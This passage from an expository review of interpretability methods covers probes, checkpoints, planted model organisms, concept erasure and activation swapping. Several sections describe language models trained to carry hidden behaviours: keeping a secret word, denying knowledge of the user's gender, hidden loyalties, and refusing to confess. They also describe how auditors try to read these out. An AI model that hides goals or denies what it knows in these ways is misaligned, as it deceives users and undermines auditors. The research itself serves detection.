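| Adds up the word vectors | 82.4 | 82.2 | 61.3 | 61.4 |
| Reads in order, averages | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Reads in order, takes maximums | 81.1 | 81.0 | 61.1 | 61.5 |
| Reads in order, keeps the last state | 80.4 | 78.4 | 63.9 | 62.9 |

The prediction about training data failed. Making tense useless hardly affected the probe. With pretrained vectors, the probe lost at most 2.6 points in the twelve comparisons for tense, subjects and objects, and in two of them it did slightly better on the filtered networks.

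The word vectors mattered far more. The pretrained vectors, GloVe, came from a model that had learned which words occur near each other in a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues trained networks on all of MultiNLI, starting from random vectors instead of GloVe lowered the probes' accuracy on tense by 12 to 24 points. For the network that adds up its word vectors, accuracy fell from 83.7 to 60.1 percent, so about 70 percent of the probe's lead over guessing depended on GloVe's training, which was for a different task. The drop also shows that these probes could detect a difference between networks when there was one.

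Even with random vectors and only past-tense pairs, the probes did better than guessing. Words that tend to accompany a tense, such as "yesterday", might explain some of this. Probing an untrained network would show how much information the network's design preserves without training.

In the filtered data, tense never varied, so the networks were never trained to ignore it. Ravichander and colleagues therefore also built an artificial task in which the useless property did vary. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. In one version, they inserted a *c* at a random position in half of the strings, regardless of the right answer. A probe could still tell well above chance whether a string contained a *c*. As they shrank the network's sentence vector from 600 numbers to 10, the network's accuracy on the main task held steady but the probe's accuracy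 fell. A network with more capacity than its task needs may keep information because nothing in its training removes it.

These results show that a network may not need tense for its task even when a probe can recover tense from it. The networks trained on mixed tenses may still have used tense, because two networks can carry the same information when only one of them uses it. The sentence vectors did contain information about tense, which matters to anyone who feeds them into another system, wherever that information came from. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative result can be more informative than a positive one. If a good probe fails, the network is less likely to depend on the property, though the researcher first has to rule out a poor choice of probe or labels.

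### How much training, and on what

Many developers save copies of a network, called checkpoints, during training. Some publish them, so anyone can run the same probe on each copy. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, did this with 37 checkpoints from the first 36,000 training steps of a 1-billion-parameter language model. The probe had to separate morally loaded sentences, such as "She betrayed the woman", from neutral ones, such as "She greeted the woman". By step 4,000 its accuracy averaged about 95 percent across the layers, and it barely changed after that.

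The model could have finished learning about morality by then, but the test could also have been too easy. A single word reveals the answer in each pair, so the probe only needs to tell "betrayed" from "greeted". Reblitz-Richardson therefore wrote 200 pairs in which a mild word changes the moral sense of the whole sentence, such as lying to one's parents "to protect" or "to humiliate" a younger brother. Probes began to succeed on these at about step 5,000, compared with step 1,000 for the easier pairs. This timing reflects the test sentences as much as the model because, as Reblitz-Richardson accepts, it depends on how easily single words reveal the answer.

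Reblitz-Richardson also tested the prediction about training data by training a model further on one of three collections of text: moral stories, repeated flat statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or text with no moral content. The probe's best accuracy afterwards was 74, 75 and 75 percent respectively, so extra training on moral text did not make moral content easier to decode than extra training on other text.

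A second measure did find a difference. Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations and recorded the smallest amount that brought a layer's probe below 60 percent. After training on flat statements, 10 of the 16 layers fell below that threshold within the tested range, compared with 6 or 7 after the other collections. The average noise level at failure was 5.63 for the flat statements, and 6.94 and 7.38 for the others. These averages add little to the layer counts, because they are exactly what results if every layer that failed did so at a noise level of 3 and every other layer is counted as 10, the highest level tested. The difference is therefore three or four layers moving one step on a coarse scale. Moral stories and non-moral text gave nearly the same result, so the repetitive form of the flat statements may matter more than their subject.

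The noise measure also needed a control for activation size. Activations in later layers are about 8 times larger than in early ones, so the same noise disturbs them less. Before Reblitz-Richardson adjusted for this, later layers seemed to tolerate 7 to 15 times as much noise as early ones. The adjustment reduced the ratio to about 2.

### Models that come with an answer key

A researcher can check a probe for tense by reading the sentence. It is harder to check a probe meant to detect whether a model's hidden state encodes the correct answer when its output is wrong, unless the model was built so that researchers know what the probe should find.

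Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned (trained further) eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 quirky models. Each model learned to answer correctly if the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a particular mistake if "Bob" appeared. In the addition problems, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so it accepts 35 + 42 = 87 and rejects 35 + 42 = 77.

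They then trained probes only on prompts with Alice. In these prompts the truth and the model's answer nearly always agree, so a probe could learn to track either, and testing only with Alice could not show which. With Bob the two differ, so a probe that tracks the truth will still give the right answer, while one that tracks what the model is about to say will repeat Bob's mistakes. Probes on the middle layers mostly gave the right answer, while those on later layers sometimes repeated the mistakes.

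To measure success, Mallen and colleagues used the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. They compared each probe with a ceiling, from a probe trained on correct labels with Alice, and a floor, from a probe trained on Bob's labels with Bob:

share of the gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In the hardest test, they trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. The best method scored 0.79, against a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, so it recovered about three-quarters of the gap. Without the jump in difficulty, the best method recovered 89 percent.

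The fine-tuning planted Bob's mistakes in models that had probably already learned much of the truth. It also rewarded correct answers to the same kinds of question whenever Alice appeared. This may have made the truth unusually easy to find, because the models needed to work it out for half of their training. A model trained to make the same mistake in every context would have had less need to work out the truth.

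*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) describes planting a secret word in a "Taboo" model, which gives hints about the word without ever saying it. The word appears nowhere in the training conversations or the prompt, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give. The paper reports that methods that read the model's activations could recover the word.

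The follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), tested separately whether the models had learned the planted knowledge. When asked to give hints about any word it liked, the Taboo model hinted at its secret word about as reliably as an ordinary model that had the secret in its prompt. Another model learned to assume that the user was a woman (a man in a second version) and to deny knowing the user's gender. It chose the appropriate answer to questions that depended on the user's gender, while the original model did no better than chance.

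One of the readouts was the logit lens, which converts the activations at a middle layer into words as if that layer were the last. It is not trained on labelled examples, so it cannot have learned the answers from them. A smaller language model then guessed the secret from the words the lens produced. Since that model might have guessed from the hints alone, Cywiński and colleagues compared its guesses with and without the readout. They also gave it the same readout from the original model, which had not been trained on the secret. Readouts from the secret-keeping models usually improved the guesses, and those from the original models usually did not.

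The Taboo model refused when asked directly for its word, and readouts taken during the refusal were largely useless. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse without using the secret, so its activations at that point may not contain it. The model's hints showed that it still had the word. A failed readout of one set of activations therefore doesn't show that the model has lost the information, just as Tulving and Pearlstone's students hadn't necessarily forgotten "cannon" when they failed to write it down.

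In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. They planted each behaviour in some models by training them on conversations that demonstrated it, and in others by training them on invented documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models in all. To check that the planting had worked, they put each model in 50 situations that should bring out its behaviour, and every model showed the behaviour more than the original model did.

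An AI agent then tried to identify the behaviours. Among models with the milder training against confession, tools that read or altered the activations raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent when the models had learned the behaviours from documents. When the models had learned the same behaviours from conversations, the agent succeeded about 34 percent of the time with or without these tools.

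### From planted content to ordinary content

Researchers plant content to test whether a readout would work on content that arises in ordinary training, but the way they plant it may make the readout look better than it is. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that they or other researchers had fine-tuned on a narrow subject, such as false facts about baking. They ran each model and its original on unrelated web text and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens (words or parts of words). When they converted this difference into words, between 20 and 80 percent of the top 20 were still relevant to the fine-tuning. An AI agent given this information identified the general subject for 91 percent of the models, while the best agent without it did so for 39 percent, even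 with 50 chances to question the model.

Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting, since a model trained only on examples about cakes can improve its predictions by always favouring cakes. They tested this by replacing the relevant part of the activations with its value in the original model. This made all three models they tried worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents, and two of them better at predicting ordinary text. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a language model into a chat assistant left little or no such trace.

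This problem had already affected the Taboo model. Cywiński and colleagues say that for an earlier draft they trained it only on material about the secret, which made the readouts unrealistically effective. They then added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

Adding unrelated material may not be enough. Minder and colleagues found that even one unrelated document for every ten about the planted facts greatly reduced the trace. One model also learned the facts less well, though, so weaker planting may explain part of the reduction. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, avoided this problem by adjusting the training until every version of a model showed its planted habit about equally often. (A model organism is a model trained to have a known behaviour so that researchers can study it.) When half of the training material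 was unrelated, an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations, became clearly less accurate in two of eight comparisons, became clearly more accurate in two others, and stayed about the same in four.

Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to plant three harmless habits, such as bringing up submarines in any discussion of the military. They kept the rate of each habit within about 6 percentage points across nearly all versions. The readouts still varied widely, and a method that made one habit easy to read could make another hard to read. Shuffling the training data made little difference, so the variation was probably not just chance.

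One of the seven methods was meant to imitate ordinary training. Szablewski and colleagues repeated a stage of the model's original training with some of the examples changed, instead of adding the habit to the finished model. This usually produced one of the versions whose habit was hardest to read. Habits were also harder to read when they trained an ordinary model of a different design on the answers of a model that already had the habit. The activation oracle identified the habit in 16.3 percent of cases for models trained this way, compared with 41.1 percent for the models that had learned it directly.

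Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found signs that tests on planted content can make a readout look worse than it is. They examined 80 published models that follow a hidden rule, for example about whether to buy a car. The fine-tuning that planted the rules had also made the models worse at conversation and their written reasoning easy to tell apart from the original model's. They planted the same rules again by direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and this repaired much of the damage. The logit lens improved most for the models whose general knowledge and conversation improved most.

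Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 19 of the models from Szablewski and colleagues. The better a model had kept its general knowledge, the more the logit lens revealed about its habit (a correlation of 0.76). In Wang and colleagues' own models, which had learned biases in medical reasoning, the direction of the correlation depended on the bias. Models with a racial bias revealed more about it if they had kept more medical knowledge, but models with a gender bias revealed less if they were better at conversation. These are correlations, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that the damage hid the content.

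Planting can therefore make content too easy to read, by leaving a constant trace of the training material, or possibly too hard, by damaging the model around it. The success rate on planted content is not a reliable estimate of the rate on ordinary content, and it could be too high or too low. Tests on planted content can still rule methods out. If a readout often misses a behaviour that a model demonstrably has, then its failure to find a behaviour in an ordinary model is only weak evidence that the behaviour is absent. A readout is more trustworthy if it works across several ways of planting the same content, including those closest to ordinary training.

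### Locating a change in the activations

A researcher can plant content without fine-tuning by adding it to the activations while the network runs. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave a language model nine short numbered sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly". They added a fixed list of numbers, or vector, to the model's activations for every word of one sentence. Half of the vectors stood for a concept such as volcanoes, and the rest were random. The words stayed the same, so the altered sentence could not be identified from the text.

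They then asked the model which sentence it was. They also trained a linear probe to answer the same question from the activations just before the model replied. Guessing would be right one time in nine, or 11.1 percent.

The model was the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, whose developers publish its checkpoints. After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe was right 98.3 percent of the time and the model 11.1 percent. In the released version, trained on trillions of tokens, the probe was right 99.1 percent of the time and the model 89.6 percent. Since a linear probe could recover nearly all the information at the point where the early model had to answer, the model's failures were not due to a lack of information.

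The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which learned from 288 labelled examples while the model got none. At that early stage, the model may also have been unable to answer any question in this form. Asking it which sentence mentions a dog would have helped show whether it failed at all such questions or only at reporting the change.

Before any training, the probe was right 37.2 percent of the time, compared with 11.3 percent when Rubin and colleagues shuffled its labels. In a separate experiment, they used networks with random weights and did not ask them a question. When the added vector was eight times the typical size of the activations, probes located it 31.5 percent of the time just after the list and 21.5 percent of the time 256 tokens later. An untrained network has not learned to monitor itself, so a probe's success here can't be evidence of introspection. Rubin and colleagues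 argue that a correct answer from the trained model is only limited evidence of introspection, because the model may be reporting one conspicuous trace without having wider access to its own processing.

They also confirmed, without using a probe, that the change reached the later tokens. They compared the activations with and without the added vector, and the difference disappeared completely when they stopped later tokens from drawing on the altered sentence. Nobody can do this kind of manipulation check on a student's memory.

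The results depended heavily on the setting. When Rubin and colleagues added the vector at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the released model's accuracy fell from 89.6 to 37.7 percent, while the probe still reached 83.1 percent. They report choosing layer 0 for their main comparison, after trying several layers and strengths, because it gave the released model its best score. The 89.6 percent therefore describes the model under favourable conditions. In the experiment without a question, the probe on the trained model scored about 14 percent even in the control where they had added nothing. They could not explain this, so they drew no conclusion about how training changes the spread of the signal.

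### When the comparison goes wrong

A change in training rarely alters only one thing. Keeping only past-tense pairs reduced the training data by more than four-fifths, so Ravichander and colleagues cut the comparison data to match. The filtering may also have changed the subject matter, since stories are more often in the past tense than instructions are, and matching the sample size doesn't correct for that. Two checkpoints differ in everything the model learned between them. The released version of OLMo 3 had also gone through later stages of training that the earlier checkpoints had not.

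One remedy is to plant different content by the same method. Cywiński and colleagues trained separate Taboo models on "gold", "moon" and "flag". If a readout produces "gold" from the first and "moon" from the second, the general effects of fine-tuning can't explain the difference, because both models were trained the same way. Crossed designs in memory research work similarly, in that each cue has to work better after the matching kind of study.

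A property may also survive from earlier training, so the researcher believes that only one network has it when both had it from the start. This happened with tense, which came largely from the pretrained word vectors. It also happened with a model that Cywiński and colleagues trained to follow instructions written in Base64, a code that represents text as strings of letters and digits. The original model could already decode some Base64, so its activations also revealed a little of the secret instruction. Running the readout on the original network exposes this problem. Choosing the content at random largely prevents it, because earlier training carries no information about which sentence comes next. Rubin and colleagues did this by altering each of the nine sentences in turn.

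The remaining danger is that researchers will decide a manipulation failed just because they dislike the result. In the tense experiment, Ravichander and colleagues used software to find the past-tense sentences, and its labels agreed with the standard ones only 89 percent of the time. Anyone who still believes that probes reveal what a task requires could say that present-tense sentences slipped through and kept tense useful. This may be partly true, and a researcher could test it by checking a sample of the pairs by hand, filtering more strictly, training the networks again, and seeing whether the probe's accuracy drops. Without such a test, the explanation is no better than Thomson and Tulving's first guess that their students had ignored the weak cues. If the filter's errors are a reason to distrust the result when the probe succeeds, they would also have been a reason to distrust it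 if the probe had failed.

Planting sometimes fails, and a separate measurement can show it. In two of Mallen and colleagues' question sets, on capital cities and authors, the models had trouble learning Bob's mistakes. The ceiling and floor were 0.93 and 0.89 for capitals, and both were 0.64 for authors. With almost no gap to recover, the formula gave absurd results, including a score of about −1,460 percent for one method. The ceiling and floor come from separate probes, so a researcher can discard these sets without knowing how well the probes trained on Alice's easy questions did on Bob's hard ones.

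Szablewski and colleagues also excluded from their main results a few models that had learned about submarines from documents, because these models showed the habit in their ordinary answers. An investigator could have identified the habit from those answers without reading any activations. The accuracy of the readouts did not affect which models were excluded.

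## Altering the hidden state to test whether its content is used

A probe can recover a property that the network never uses. Ravichander and colleagues found that networks encoded tense even when it was useless for their task, and the probe's accuracy did not show whether the task needed it. To find out whether a network uses some content, researchers change that content inside the network and check whether the output changes.

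### What an observer can read and what the system uses

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they train a classifier to tell from a brain scan what a person is looking at. In *Decoding the Brain* (2019), Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein gave the name "decoder's dictum" to the assumption that if a classifier can decode some information from a pattern of brain activity, this is strong evidence that the pattern represents that information. They argued that the dictum is false. The classifier's success shows that an experimenter can extract the information, but the rest of the brain may be unable to extract it, or may do nothing with it.

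For example, everything a person sees passes through the retina, so a powerful enough classifier could use retinal activity to tell faces from houses. Yet few people would conclude that the retina represents faces.

One reply is to trust only linear classifiers, for the same reason that many researchers prefer linear probes. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, call this a decent heuristic, but a later stage of the system may not use information even when it could easily extract it.

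A probe tests only whether part of a system carries information about a property. Harding summarised a stricter standard in 2023. For the part to represent the property during a task, it must carry the information, the system must use that information to do the task, and it must be possible for the part to misrepresent the property. Geiger and colleagues apply this standard to a network that takes two pairs of pictures and classifies them as alike if both pairs match or neither does. Suppose one internal variable is 1 when the two faces in the second pair have the same expression. The variable carries that information, and the network's answer depends on it. If an experimenter sets the variable to 0 while the faces match, it misrepresents the expressions, and the network gives the same wrong answer it would give if it had misclassified them.

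The hardest part is establishing that the network can misrepresent. Suppose it treats one pair of different faces as the same. We could say that it misrepresents this pair, or that it correctly follows an odd rule under which the pair counts as the same. Geiger and colleagues accept that calling this an error means preferring a simpler rule that fits the network slightly less well. They suggest that the simpler rule may be preferable because it predicts more of what the network does.

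Whether a network uses a piece of information also depends on the task. A network might need tense to translate a sentence but not to judge its sentiment, so researchers who claim that it "uses tense" should name the task.

### Removing a direction

Suppose two activations are (2, 1) for a past-tense sentence and (1, 3) for a present-tense one, and a linear probe multiplies them by 0.6 and 0.8 and adds the results. The weights form a direction, *w* = (0.6, 0.8), whose length is 1. An experimenter removes this direction from the activations *h* with the formula

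*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w*) *w*

where *h* · *w* is the probe's weighted sum. For the past-tense sentence the sum is 2, so *h*′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). For the present-tense sentence it is 3, so *h*′ = (1, 3) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.8, 0.6). The probe's sum is now 0 for both sentences, and it can't tell them apart. But a new probe that looks only at the first activation can, because it is 0.8 for one sentence and −0.8 for the other.

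The original activations differ by (1, −2), and removing the component along that direction instead would have turned both into (2, 1). The probe's weights separated the two sentences but did not point in that direction.

The method in *LEACE* (2023) finds the smallest change that leaves the activations uncorrelated with the property. If the experimenter knows the label *z* of each input *x*, the formula is

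*x*′ = *x* − Σ<sub>XZ</sub> Σ<sub>ZZ</sub><sup>+</sup> (*z* − E[*z*])

Here Σ<sub>XZ</sub> is the covariance between activations and labels, Σ<sub>ZZ</sub> is the variance of the labels, the plus sign marks a generalised inverse, and E[*z*] is the average label. For a property with two values, the formula shifts each group's activations so that their average equals the overall average. In the example, both sentences move to (1.5, 2). Another version learns the change from labelled examples and then needs no labels for new inputs. Afterwards, no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than one that ignores the activations, a condition that *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) and other work on erasure call linear guardedness.

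An older method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear probe, removes its direction, and repeats this on what is left until no linear probe beats chance. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar and colleagues used it to erase properties such as part of speech from BERT's activations. They then passed the altered activations to the layer that predicts words and measured how the predictions changed. If BERT uses a property to predict words, erasing it should make the predictions worse. They found that high probe accuracy did not mean that BERT used the property in this way, so ranking properties by probe accuracy doesn't show which ones matter most to BERT's predictions.

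A network may not use the content of a hidden state even when its developers put that content there to be used. Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, studied a model that answers questions about images after producing a few vectors trained to resemble the relevant part of the image. They trained five versions and then replaced these vectors with zeros, added noise to them, or swapped in vectors from another question. Accuracy on their main benchmark changed by at most about four points, although it differed by more than 13 points between versions. In the version whose accuracy changed most, every alteration improved it. The model did not need the vectors when it had access to the image, though it might have relied on them if it had nothing else.

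### Swapping activations and steering

Erasure tests whether a network needs some content. An experimenter can also replace the content and predict the new output. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from addition, where a network might store whether to carry a one.

1. Run the network on "The sum of 18 and 11 is", which needs no carry, and save the activations.
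2. Run it on "The sum of 27 and 64 is", which does, and replace the part that supposedly stores the carry with the saved version.
3. Let the network finish. Without the swap it answers 91. If the replaced part stores the carry and nothing else, it should now answer 81.

A correct prediction is better evidence than a drop in accuracy, because random damage would rarely produce exactly 81. The part to replace is usually a direction rather than a single activation. Researchers often find it by training a mapping to make such swaps succeed.

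Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations, *h*′ = *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers find *v* by comparing activations for contrasting prompts, such as honest and dishonest statements. If steering changes the output predictably, this shows that later layers respond to the direction, but not that the network ordinarily uses it to represent the property. The paper's claim that such changes confirm that a network uses these representations to make decisions is therefore too strong.

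### "Refit the Probe"

A common shortcut is to remove only the probe's own direction and measure how much worse the network does. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested this shortcut on tasks where the network must keep track of something as it reads:

- whether the number of 1s so far in a string of 0s and 1s is odd (parity)
- which of six arrangements three objects are in after a series of rearrangements
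- how many brackets are currently open, up to ten

Jiang trained five kinds of four-layer network: a transformer, the design behind most language models; two versions of Mamba, a newer design; and two older recurrent networks, LSTM and GRU. Training each kind four times on each of three tasks produced 60 networks.

Jiang removed the direction of a probe for the tracked quantity, then trained a new probe on the altered activations. In 58 of the 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. Accuracy also recovered with new probes when Jiang removed every direction that the old probe had used (ten for the bracket task).

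Removing the single direction lowered the transformer's accuracy on brackets by close to a third. It lowered the other networks' accuracy on parity and rearrangements by between 0 and 4.9 percent. These results don't show that the transformer needs the bracket count, or that the other networks don't need the quantities they track. Jiang shows why with a network that stores a value *y* twice, as (*y*, *y*). If the probe reads the first copy, removing its direction leaves (0, *y*). The network then fails if its later layers read the first copy and succeeds if they read the second. In both cases the hidden state still contains *y*, so the result doesn't show whether the network needs it.

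Jiang then used iterative nullspace projection, removing up to 100 of the 128 directions in a layer, and compared the effect with removing the same number of random directions. The cost is the share of the network's lead over chance that it loses:

cost = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

The table gives averages over four networks. The percentage in brackets is chance.

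| Task | Network | New probe after erasure | Cost of erasure | Cost of random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Transformer | 65.6% (50%) | 94.5% | 0.1% |
| Parity | Mamba | 51.2% (50%) | 46.4% | 0.0% |
| Parity | LSTM | 85.9% (50%) | 96.5% | 0.0% |
| Rearrangements | Transformer | 19.4% (16.7%) | 96.8% | 3.9% |
| Brackets | Transformer | 31.4% (9.1%) | 93.2% | 58.6% |

On parity and rearrangements, nine of the ten combinations of task and design lost between 78 and 98 percent of their lead. Random removal reduced the lead by at most 3.9 percent. The small effects of removing one direction were therefore misleading.

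In these tests, the probed quantity was also the answer the network had to give, and for parity and rearrangements Jiang usually tested the last layer. The networks almost certainly needed the answer just before giving it, so the large drops in performance are unsurprising. The tests are more useful as a positive control, because removing a single direction failed to show that the networks needed this content.

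After the erasure, a new probe still identified parity correctly in the LSTM 85.9 percent of the time. By Jiang's own argument, the large drop in performance therefore shows only that the network needed the removed directions, not that it needed parity. In one of the four Mamba networks, removing 23 directions lowered a new probe's accuracy to 51.4 percent, yet the network performed as well as before. It may have used parity in some nonlinear form.

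On brackets, removing 100 random directions did so much harm that comparing it with erasure means little. With only 32 directions removed, the transformer lost 82.9 percent from erasure and 3.8 percent from random removal.

Jiang also trained existing language models on these tasks. On parity, erasing 256 or fewer of their 768 directions removed 71 percent of Pythia-160M's lead and 89 percent of Mamba-130M's, while erasing random directions removed 2.4 and 1.3 percent. The results varied widely between runs, and most of the erasures were incomplete. In Mamba-130M, the probe for bracket depth was most accurate at the last layer (99 percent), where removing its direction caused a 0.7 percent loss. Four layers earlier, removing the probe's direction caused a 46 percent loss. The layer where a property is easiest to read may therefore not be the one where the network is most sensitive to losing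 the probe's direction.

In a separate experiment, Jiang trained four-layer networks to predict different things from the same strings of brackets. Some learned to predict the type of the most recent bracket still open, and others learned to predict the depth, meaning how many brackets were open. Jiang then probed both groups for the type, using test strings balanced so that neither the bracket counts nor the last four symbols revealed it. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. At the third layer, probes were right 96.1 percent of the time for transformers trained on type and 54.3 percent for those trained on depth. For Mamba, the figures were 80.4 and 50.3 percent.

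This property was much easier to decode from networks that had learned to predict it, unlike tense in the work of Ravichander and colleagues. But Jiang could not reproduce the difference in models with 1.4 billion parameters. Some early results in these larger models suggested a difference between Pythia and Mamba, but it disappeared when Jiang compared models that did the task equally well. Jiang also tested whether the small networks trained on depth depended more on a single direction than those trained on type, and found no such pattern.

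### How the circle can return

Interventions are supposed to provide evidence that a probe can't, but researchers can interpret their results just as circularly. Suppose a researcher uses a probe to find a direction for sarcasm in the hidden state, then removes that direction. If the model's replies change, the researcher concludes that the model uses information about sarcasm. If they don't, the researcher decides that the direction was the wrong one and looks for another, so no result could show that the model doesn't use this information.

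Jiang found that the direction is often the wrong one, which makes the second response tempting. A researcher can settle whether it is wrong in a given case by using a new probe, without relying on the model's replies. This is a manipulation check, like asking students what they thought of as they studied BLACK. With this check, the researcher can decide in advance how to interpret each outcome.

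| | Behaviour changes more than after random removal | Behaviour does not change |
|---|---|---|
| New probe recovers the property | The network relies on the removed directions but may not need the property | The network may be using what remains |
| New probe fails | Evidence that the network needs the property | Evidence that the network does not need the property in a linearly readable form |

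If a new probe can still recover the property after erasure, the researcher should erase more and test again. If the new probe fails and behaviour stays the same, the researcher should either accept that the prediction failed or state, before testing further, what result would show that the network uses the property nonlinearly.

### Erasing too much or too little

Even when a new probe fails, the erasure may also have removed something else. Past-tense sentences contain "yesterday" more often than present-tense ones, so a probe for tense can do better by also using signs of that word. Removing the probe's direction then damages the information about both tense and "yesterday". If the network predicts words less well afterwards, the cause may be the damage to the information about "yesterday" rather than tense.

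In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found that a probe gave some weight to other features even when they made conditions as favourable as they could for it to learn only the intended property. They argue that this limits any method that relies on such a probe to remove a property. Repeating the removal can make the problem worse, because each new probe can use whatever correlated features are left. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes a partial remedy called SPLINCE, which erases a property while preserving the covariance between the activations and the labels of the main task.

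Erasure can also leave some of the target information in the state. Suppose a state stores two independent bits and we want to erase their parity. Each bit is 1 half of the time whether the parity is 0 or 1, so the average state is already the same for both parities. LEACE would therefore change nothing, and a small nonlinear probe could still recover the parity. Jiang cites work by Ravfogel and colleagues (2022) in which an erasure that defeated one kind of nonlinear probe did not defeat another.

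The property may also survive within subsets of the inputs, because equal averages over all sentences don't guarantee equal averages among the questions or among the statements. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes erasure over all inputs from erasure within each class of the task. If a network processes questions differently from statements, it might still use tense in questions after an erasure that looked complete.

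### Matching any network to any algorithm

Researchers who swap activations often want to show that a network follows a whole algorithm, such as adding the units, carrying a one and then adding the tens. They look for a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables such that swapping activations has the same effect as swapping the corresponding variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, such a mapping exists between any network and any algorithm for the same task if the mapping can be as complicated as we like.

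The main assumptions are that every input produces different activations at each layer, that for each possible answer every layer has some activations that would produce it, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm and gives the right answers. Because the activations identify the input, an unlimited mapping can act as a lookup table. Given the activations for two inputs, it can look up the answer the algorithm would give after the swap and substitute activations that produce that answer. The swap then succeeds because the mapping itself carries out the algorithm.

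Sutter and colleagues showed that researchers can find such mappings in practice. In one task, a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango, and must complete the sentence "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". With a flexible nonlinear mapping, every swap had the predicted effect even in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear mappings worked nearly perfectly only in the fully trained model, and their success during training roughly followed the model's progress on the task.

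One reply is to allow only linear mappings. Sutter and colleagues advise this when there is reason to believe the network stores the relevant content linearly. But they admit they can't formally justify the intuition that linear mappings are more trustworthy. Some networks also store content nonlinearly.

Linear mappings can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues describe a network in which one activation encodes the gender of a sentence's subject but has no effect on anything later, while another determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. Suppose that these two activations are (−2, −1) for "man" and (2, −1) for "woman", and the verb is plural when the second number is positive. Both subjects therefore get "is". The two numbers sum to −3 for "man" and 1 for "woman", so swapping the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from "woman" into "man" adds 2 to each number.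 This turns (−2, −1) into (0, 1), and the verb becomes "are". The verb changes because the mapping has combined two directions that the network keeps separate, but the result makes it look as if the network makes verbs plural after feminine subjects.

They call such a result a parasite feature and produced this one in a real language model, Pythia-1B, with a mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They also found a direction that seemed to control carrying in Llama 3.1 8B. When they removed the two dimensions the mapping had used, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, compared with an average of 99.12 percent after removing random pairs of dimensions. They take this as strong evidence that the model does not use those two dimensions to add, but they note that models can sometimes compensate for a removed part.

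Jiang's result weakens that evidence, because removing two dimensions probably leaves the carry readable elsewhere. But Sutter, Yao and colleagues have a second argument. In the suspect cases, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the output. When they tested a feature the model should use, whether the subject is singular or plural, they could line up the two directions.

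In 2024, Makelov and colleagues had already described a similar effect, in which swaps work by activating a normally inactive direction. They objected that such swaps rely on parts of the activations that don't affect later layers. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation can partly overlap with those parts, so a result that relies on them isn't necessarily false. This reply doesn't apply to the example of gender and verbs, because the two properties are unrelated in English.

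Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but question what follows from it. On their view, a network that matches an algorithm under some complicated mapping does implement it in a minimal sense, since the mapping tells us how to control the network. But the mapping may not explain much, because we usually want an explanation to predict what a network will do with inputs we haven't tried, and a mapping that doesn't reflect how the network works is unlikely to do that.

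An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. The flexible mapping failed when they trained it on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names. But testing on new examples of the same kind is not enough, because the mappings that joined gender to verbs and those that found the supposed carry worked on sentences and sums outside their training data.

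### Safeguards for an intervention

Suppose a researcher claims that a language model uses the subject's grammatical number to choose between "is" and "are". The researcher erases number from one layer, trains a new probe to check the erasure, and finds that the model often picks the wrong verb.

The researcher should then remove the same number of random directions from the same layer, choosing ones that vary about as much from input to input as the probe's directions do, since removing a direction that barely varies changes little. When Jiang used single random directions whose variation was within 20 percent of the probe direction's, removing them never worsened performance by more than 0.4 percent. Comparing variation can also show that a null result is uninformative. In Mamba-130M, the probe's direction for parity varied no more than a random one, so the tiny effect of removing it couldn't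 show whether the model used parity.

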